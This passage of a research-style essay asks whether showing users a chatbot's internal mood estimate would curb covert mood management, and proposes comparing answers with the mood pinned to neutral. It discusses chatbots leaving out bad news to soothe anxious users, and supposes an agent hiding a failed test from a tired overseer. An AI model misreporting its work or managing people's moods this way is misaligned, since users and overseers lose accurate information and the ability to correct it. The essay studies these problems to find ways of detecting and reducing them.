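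An age estimate of 25 for a 53-year-old can be proved wrong with a birth certificate, but no equivalent record exists for feelings. If the café owner rejects the label "anxious", she might be right, she might not have noticed how tense she is, or she might have been anxious when she typed the message and calmed down since. If she were asked again an hour later, she would be describing a different moment.

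A user may not need to know her true mood to use a dashboard. She can be quite sure that she wants to hear the bad news about her savings even if she can't be sure how she feels. A control that lets her say how the system should treat her is therefore easier to justify than one that asks her to confirm her mood. But a company still can't establish that its mood estimates are right 90% of the time without deciding whose account of the mood counts as correct.

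### Whether people correct what they see

People will correct text profiles when they have time, evidence and a reason to do it. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) with MyScholarQA, a research assistant that infers a profile from papers the user selects. Each sentence in the profile describes the user's knowledge, views or research style and cites passages from the papers. Users can edit these sentences or switch them off. A language model writes the profile, but the tool doesn't read that model's activations, and the profile doesn't cover mood.

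Twenty-one computer science researchers spent about half of a 90-minute session reviewing their profiles and changing poor inferences. They then chose how the assistant should tailor its reports. They were satisfied with 73% of what they judged, which included the profiles, the suggested actions and how the reports carried out those actions. About 28% of complaints about the profiles concerned terms or details that didn't fit the person's field, and another 18% concerned claims that were true of some papers but not of the researcher in general. A mood profile could easily contain the second kind of error, such as describing someone as an anxious person because of one sleepless night.

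The corrections contained information the developers couldn't easily have obtained another way. Balepur and colleagues asked four language models to predict which outputs the participants would find unsatisfactory, and none did better than always guessing the most common answer. Developers therefore can't assume that a second AI system will catch the errors users would object to.

People were more hesitant with KnowMe, an earlier program that inferred personality from social media posts. Springer and colleagues report that users were reluctant to correct its description of them, even when they disagreed with it. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am". The reactions may have differed because MyScholarQA's users had their own papers to check against and the researchers were paying them to look for mistakes, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish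 the reason. Mood seems closer to personality in this respect, because people have less evidence to point to when they disagree.

An emotion estimate also changes much faster than a research profile. Several MyScholarQA users liked the idea of describing themselves once and having the system remember, but someone who corrects "anxious" to "calm" may have to do it again two messages later. The café owner came to the chatbot for business advice and is unlikely to keep correcting its estimate of her feelings. Giving it a single lasting instruction not to leave out bad news because of her mood would take her much less effort, provided the system followed it.

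## Whether disclosure would reduce covert mood management

Covert mood management may work only while the user doesn't notice it. Li and colleagues draw on ingratiation theory, Edward Jones's account from the 1960s of how people win one another's approval. According to that theory, flattery often depends on the flatterer hiding that they have adjusted a view to please someone. If comforting answers from chatbots work the same way, showing users the mood estimate should make those answers less effective. That conclusion rests on several premises, some with much better evidence than others.

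### Five premises

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The readout of the user's mood is accurate | Doubtful, since one emoji changed a mood probe's label in half of the test messages |
| The readout captures the variable that drives the answer | Untested for mood |
| Someone looks at the readout and understands it | Plausible, since TalkTuner's participants managed this with demographic readings, though novelty may have helped |
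| That person can act on it | True of age or gender, which users can pin, but not yet of mood |
| The action changes the answer or the developer's incentives | Good for answers when researchers edit demographic attributes, absent for incentives |

The second premise, that the displayed estimate influences what the chatbot says, is the weakest. Better labels could make a gauge more accurate and better design could make it easier to understand, but neither would help if a chatbot leaves out bad news because of something other than the displayed estimate. The premise is plausible because telling a model that the user is lonely or distressed changes its answers. However, those changes may not depend on an estimate that a gauge could display.

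Huang and colleagues imagine an auditing tool that would close the same gap in hiring. It would compare two matched résumés and test whether swapping a single internal feature changes the model's assessment.

A large trial of personalised chatbots also leaves the question open. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received a summary of each person's answers to a long survey, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the control group's received no personal information. Personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. This is mildly reassuring about personalisation in general. However, the chatbots used what people had stated in the survey or in earlier chats,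 not attributes inferred in the activations, and the researchers didn't count what the chatbots left out.

### Noticing the estimate and trusting the answer less

The simplest way a dashboard could help is by prompting users to discount the answer, which would work for excessive praise but not for omitted facts. For example, the café owner might see "anxious, 80%" beside an answer that praises her menu and omits that her savings will run out after five months. She could easily discount the praise and still not learn about her savings.

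Some invented numbers show how much an ideally sceptical user could gain. Suppose half of all business plans have a serious flaw, and the chatbot never invents one. It mentions a real flaw in 85% of its answers when it estimates that the user is calm, but in only 55% when it estimates that the user is anxious. If an answer mentions no flaw, the chance that the plan has one anyway is:

$$\text{calm: } \frac{0.5\times 0.15}{0.5\times 0.15+0.5}\approx 0.13 \qquad\qquad \text{anxious: } \frac{0.5\times 0.45}{0.5\times 0.45+0.5}\approx 0.31$$

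An anxious user who knew these rates should therefore be more than twice as suspicious of an answer without warnings. The gauge shows neither rate, so she would have to guess how much less to trust the answer. Even if she guessed correctly, she still wouldn't know what was wrong with her plan. A read-only gauge is probably most useful as a prompt to ask a question such as "Is there any bad news you haven't mentioned?" Asking might well work, but she could do so without a gauge.

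Research on human advice gives little reason to expect that people will discount biased advice enough, even when warned about the bias. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students also read a warning that the suggestions came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

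*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports three studies of ads matched to people's personalities. The matched ads were more persuasive than the others, and a pop-up warning had no meaningful effect on that advantage.

Disclosure has worked in some laboratory experiments, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A mood gauge reading such as "Anxious, 80%", by contrast, doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with the answer, and many users would take it as a sign that the chatbot is paying attention.

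Disclosure might help more if it is well timed. In their review of earlier work, Huang and colleagues note that explanations of AI decisions often have a negligible effect on over-reliance. Explanations do better when users ask for them or when the system has just violated users' expectations, but a comforting answer is unlikely to do that.

### The pinned-mood comparison

A more useful display would show what the estimate does to the answer. One way to measure this is to generate many answers to the same message, some with the mood estimate as the model inferred it and some with the estimate pinned to neutral. The pinned-mood comparison is the difference in how often the two sets mention a flaw:

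$$\Delta = P(\text{mentions flaw}\mid \text{mood pinned to neutral}) - P(\text{mentions flaw}\mid \text{mood as inferred})$$

The table applies this to four imaginary chatbots that receive the café owner's message. The numbers are invented. The mood gauge shows "anxious, 80%" in every case.

| Chatbot | Mentions the savings, mood as inferred | Mentions the savings, mood pinned to neutral | Δ, in percentage points |
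|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 85% | 30 |
| B | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| C | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 60% | −30 |

A gauge that shows a chatbot's estimate of a user's mood can't distinguish between these four chatbots. Chatbot A leaves out bad news because of its estimate. Chatbot B leaves it out just as often, but for some other reason, such as poor arithmetic. Chatbot C is candid whatever it infers about the user. Chatbot D is more careful with anxious users, so fixing its estimate of their mood at neutral would make its answers worse.

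Regenerated answers vary by chance, so the comparison needs a fairly large number of them. The 95% confidence interval for chatbot A is about 18 to 42 points with 100 answers for each setting, but about −8 to 68 points with only ten.

It also needs the same controls as any steering experiment. If pushing the activations equally far in a random direction raised chatbot A's rate from 55% to 70%, only the remaining 15 points of the pin's effect would be specific to mood. The pin would also have to leave the emotion behind the reply unchanged.

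### Letting users compare answers

The café owner couldn't calculate Δ herself, because she doesn't know which fact to count, but software could. A second language model could list the points that appear in most of the neutral answers but not in the one she received, and the display could read "Nine of ten answers written as if you were calm mention your savings. This one doesn't." She would learn far more from that than from "anxious, 80%", and she could act on it even if she disagreed with the estimate of her mood. Generating ten extra answers for every message would be expensive, so a company might offer the comparison only for questions about money, health or other serious decisions.

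Some evidence from human advisers suggests that this kind of contrast helps. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people corrected for biased advice better when they saw it explicitly contrasted with unbiased advice. *Biased advice*, a set of experiments on disclosure rules, found that requiring disclosure improved laypeople's performance when unbiased advisers were also available. A neutral answer from the same chatbot is only partly like unbiased advice, because it shares every fault that has nothing to do with mood. For example, if the model can't do the arithmetic, both answers will leave out the savings.

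Users can already run a crude version of this test without a dashboard. The café owner could open a new chat, remove the sentence about her nerves and present the plan as a stranger's. Li and colleagues similarly compared responses to a stranger's post and to the user's own to measure how much criticism the models withheld. Rewording the prompt changes the text as well as the mood estimate, so the test can't show which change affected the answer, but a user who only wants the criticism doesn't need to know which one did.

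Some people would use the controls to get more flattery. A user who enjoys reassurance, for example, could pin "fragile" and keep getting pleasant answers. If the display states that this setting leaves out criticism, the mood management is no longer covert, and adults arguably have a right to choose it. But users can't tell from a button labeled only "fragile" that they will miss criticism. A sensible rule would let a pinned mood change the tone of an answer but not remove facts that bear on someone's safety or a major decision. Viégas and Wattenberg think steerable dashboards could be especially important for protecting children, in which case a parent might need to control the settings.

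### Developers and auditors

Developers can use the same readouts without relying on users to notice anything. They could write 500 business plans, each with a planted flaw, and add sentences that make the writer seem calm, anxious or lonely. Because they know the flaws, they can count how often the model omits them, calculate Δ and retrain the model if the difference is large. One round of testing could benefit every user, including those who never open a dashboard.

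Li and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, in which evaluators check how a model behaves in emotionally sensitive conversations. They also suggest that developers separate empathy from judgement during training, so that a model can sound kind without withdrawing its criticism.

In the earlier invented example of training on ratings, anxious users gave comforting answers a 9 and candid answers a 7. Suppose developers catch a comforting answer's omission with probability *q* and subtract a penalty *c* from the answer's rating. The comforting answer's average rating is then 9 − *qc*, which is lower than the candid answer's only if *qc* is greater than 2. If the checks catch 40% of omissions, the penalty has to be more than 5 points. Weak checks therefore need large penalties, which a company may not want to impose if it fears losing satisfied users.

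Training a model against a readout may make the readout less accurate, so developers would do better to penalise the omissions directly and use the readout only for checking.

Developers can discover much of this problem without reading any activations, which complicates the case for disclosure. They can vary the user's stated mood and count how often the response omits the flaw. A readout could also show which estimate caused an omission, and it could cover moods that users reveal only through typos or short sentences. Both would help a developer repair a model.

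Outside auditors have fewer options because they can't pin anything inside a closed model. They could run the text-only test on their own, or a regulator could require companies to give them access. A published limit on Δ would be one way to apply Viégas and Wattenberg's comparison with speedometers and speed limits. Testing by developers and auditors looks more promising than hoping that users will discount what they read, but it works only if someone has a reason to fix the problems the tests find.

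### The moods of raters and overseers

In the same way, a model could estimate the moods of the people who judge its work. There seems to be no published study of this, so what follows is only a possibility.

Suppose an engineer is supervising an AI agent that writes software. At midnight the engineer types, "Please tell me it's finally working." The agent's report describes eleven tests that passed and omits the twelfth, which failed. If the agent would have mentioned the failure to a well-rested engineer, it has managed the engineer's mood, as a chatbot might manage the café owner's. The omission could affect more people, because others rely on the engineer's approval.

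Training on raters' judgements could encourage this behaviour. Often the model never interacts with the person who rates its answer. But if raters write their own prompts, the wording may show that they are tired or impatient, and tired raters may be less likely to notice a missing warning. The model could then learn that omissions are penalised less when a prompt has those signs. Experiments with simulated users by Williams, Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could happen even if few raters are tired.

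The pinned-mood comparison would work here as well. Researchers could plant a failed test and count how often the agent reports it, both with the agent's own estimate of the overseer's mood and with that estimate pinned to neutral. Someone other than the overseer should check the results, because an exhausted overseer is badly placed to judge whether exhaustion has affected the report. Companies could also have one person write a prompt and another rate the answers, so that the prompt doesn't contain clues about the rater's mood. One drawback of a gauge of raters' moods is that their employer could use it to monitor them.

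### Flattery that leaves no trace in the mood estimate

Much flattery doesn't depend on the user's mood. The models that Li and colleagues tested often dropped their criticism when given no information about the user's mood. Adding a mood raised the rate, but on average the increase was smaller than the original rate. Even if a display eliminated the effect of mood, the models would still withhold most of the criticism they withhold now.

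A chatbot that flatters everyone would have a Δ of zero and an ordinary reading on the mood gauge. Presenting the same plan as a stranger's and comparing the replies would reveal the flattery, because this removes the reason to flatter the user instead of changing only the mood. That comparison is therefore the place to start for reducing sycophancy in general. The mood comparison is for the narrower problem of chatbots that are less candid with people who are upset.

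### Gauges that reassure without informing

A display can make people trust a system more even if it gives them no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from an older experiment at a library's copying machine. When someone with only a few pages to copy asked to go first, 60% of people agreed. When the person added the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, almost the same share as when the person gave a real reason.

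Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to use an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no information, such as that the recommendation would work best because the algorithm had calculated it. The other ten saw real explanations, which mentioned calories and how certain the system was.

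Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. Those groups also gave similar ratings of trust. With only ten people in a group, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the result justifies little beyond running larger studies.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by contrast, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to decide whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Such explanations may be less persuasive when people already have an opinion. The café owner has come to the chatbot because she is unsure, so she is probably more like the people planning meals.

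Studies of displays that read activations also have mixed results. *Neural Transparency* found that its display increased people's trust without changing their designs. In the later trial by Karny and colleagues, trust rose slightly among people who saw no readings and didn't rise among those who did. A gauge won't necessarily falsely reassure its users, but a company could easily install one that does, and users would have trouble telling the difference. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with no explanation. For a mood gauge, the placebo would be a sham gauge that moves convincingly but independently of the conversation.

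### Disclosure as a licence for worse advice

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Cain's dissertation describes the experiment, in which 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely, while estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed its value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators saw a note under the advice disclosing this conflict.

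| | Shared interest | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimators' errors | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, a change that wasn't statistically significant and didn't make up for the extra exaggeration. Students tended to underestimate the jars, which were worth $18.16 on average, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A second experiment avoided this weakness by using house prices, which people estimated better. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed. The effects on people's earnings were similar to those in the first experiment.

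Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has received a warning.

The first explanation could apply to chatbots even if they have no deliberate strategy. If users who see "anxious" start to mistrust obvious reassurance, training on their ratings would favour reassurance that is harder to recognise. The second explanation depends on guilt, so it applies more naturally to the company than to the model. A company that displays a mood gauge might feel less responsible for correcting the answers, and it could point to the gauge when someone complained. Publishing the rate of omissions would give the company less of an excuse than publishing the mood estimate, because the rate measures the harm itself.

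*The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which disclosure also backfired. It can make people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, if they feel obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. This seems less likely with a chatbot, which has no commission to lose, though someone who treats a chatbot as a friend might still hesitate to reject its advice.

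### Other people who could use the estimate

A readable mood estimate would help people who want to influence the user. An advertiser who could see that a café owner was anxious would know when to offer her an expensive loan. Warnings about personality-targeted ads have failed, which suggests that another notice wouldn't protect her.

Displaying the estimate turns activations, which are long lists of numbers that nobody outside the company can easily interpret, into a record like "anxious, 80%, Tuesday, 11:40 p.m." that someone can store, sell or steal. The model forms the estimate either way, but a company could reduce the risk by computing the reading only when the user opens the panel, deleting it when the chat ends and keeping it away from its advertising business. The pinned-mood comparison also exposes less, since a message about missing savings doesn't need to include her mood.

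Viégas and Wattenberg answer the concern that malicious users could misuse a dashboard by comparing it to a speedometer, which may tempt some drivers to see how fast the car can go but still makes driving safer. They also argue that even if harmful systems might learn to fool the readout, people at least gain an advantage by seeing information about the system's internal state that the system may not be able to use. A user can give that advantage away by putting the reading in the chat, and it would be natural to correct a mood gauge by writing, "Your panel shows that I'm anxious, but I'm fine." A separate control for corrections would be safer.

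### An experiment that could decide the matter

No published trial appears to have tested whether showing people a mood estimate reduces omissions. A good trial would start with an open model that has a clearly positive Δ, because otherwise there would be no mood management for a display to reduce. If no ordinary model qualified, the researchers could train one to manage users' moods and tell participants about the training afterwards.

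Participants would then use the chatbot to judge a business plan with a planted flaw, under time pressure and with a bonus for the right decision. The researchers would assign them at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What participants see | What the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| No display | An ordinary chat window | How often the problem occurs |
| Read-only gauge | The model's estimate of their mood | Whether noticing the estimate helps |
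| Editable gauge | The estimate, with a pin and a second answer | Whether comparing answers helps |
| Sham gauge | Readings replayed from another participant | Whether any moving gauge would do as well |

All participants should be able to regenerate an answer. Otherwise, the editable gauge might perform better simply because it gives people a second chance to see the flaw.

The main outcomes would be omissions and false agreement. The researchers would count an omission if the chatbot didn't mention the planted flaw before the participant made a decision. To measure false agreement, they could have every participant make the same mistaken claim, such as that the savings will last a year, and record whether the chatbot accepted it. They should also record each participant's decision, because participants might ignore a warning. Ratings of trust or enjoyment couldn't replace these measures,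 since a sham gauge might score well on both.

The trial would need about 160 people in each group, or 640 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in omissions from 45% to 30%, and more to allow for several comparisons. It should also last longer than one session, because a one-day trial of a mood gauge could give a misleading result. In *Tailored to you*, people were less willing to take a personalised chatbot's advice after the first session, but much of that gap had closed by the fifth. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the personalisation intrusive at first. That can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbot with a memory had nothing stored yet on the first day, although its instructions already differed from those of the control group's chatbot.

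The trial by Karny and colleagues comes closest to testing whether disclosure would reduce covert mood management, since it randomly assigned people to no readings, a fixed chart or a live display. But the displays showed the chatbot's traits rather than the user's mood, participants couldn't edit them, and the trial had no sham version. The researchers measured how closely people's ratings matched the readings, but didn't measure whether the chatbot left anything out.

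Two of their participants show why a sham group matters. Both saw the fixed chart, which the researchers had calculated before the conversation began. One noticed that the chatbot had become "incredibly robotic and uncaring" although the chart still showed some empathy, and based the rating on that observation. The other used the chart as a guide and rated the chatbot mildly sycophantic, although the chatbot's score had been strongly on the honest side for 10 of 13 turns. If many people respond like the second participant, a sham mood gauge could change their opinion of an answer almost as much as a real one.

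If the real gauge reduced omissions no more than the sham did, any benefit would probably come from reminding people to be careful, and a printed reminder would be cheaper. If only the editable gauge helped, designers should build comparisons and omit the percentage. If neither helped, the case for showing mood estimates to users would be weak, though developers could still use them to test their models.
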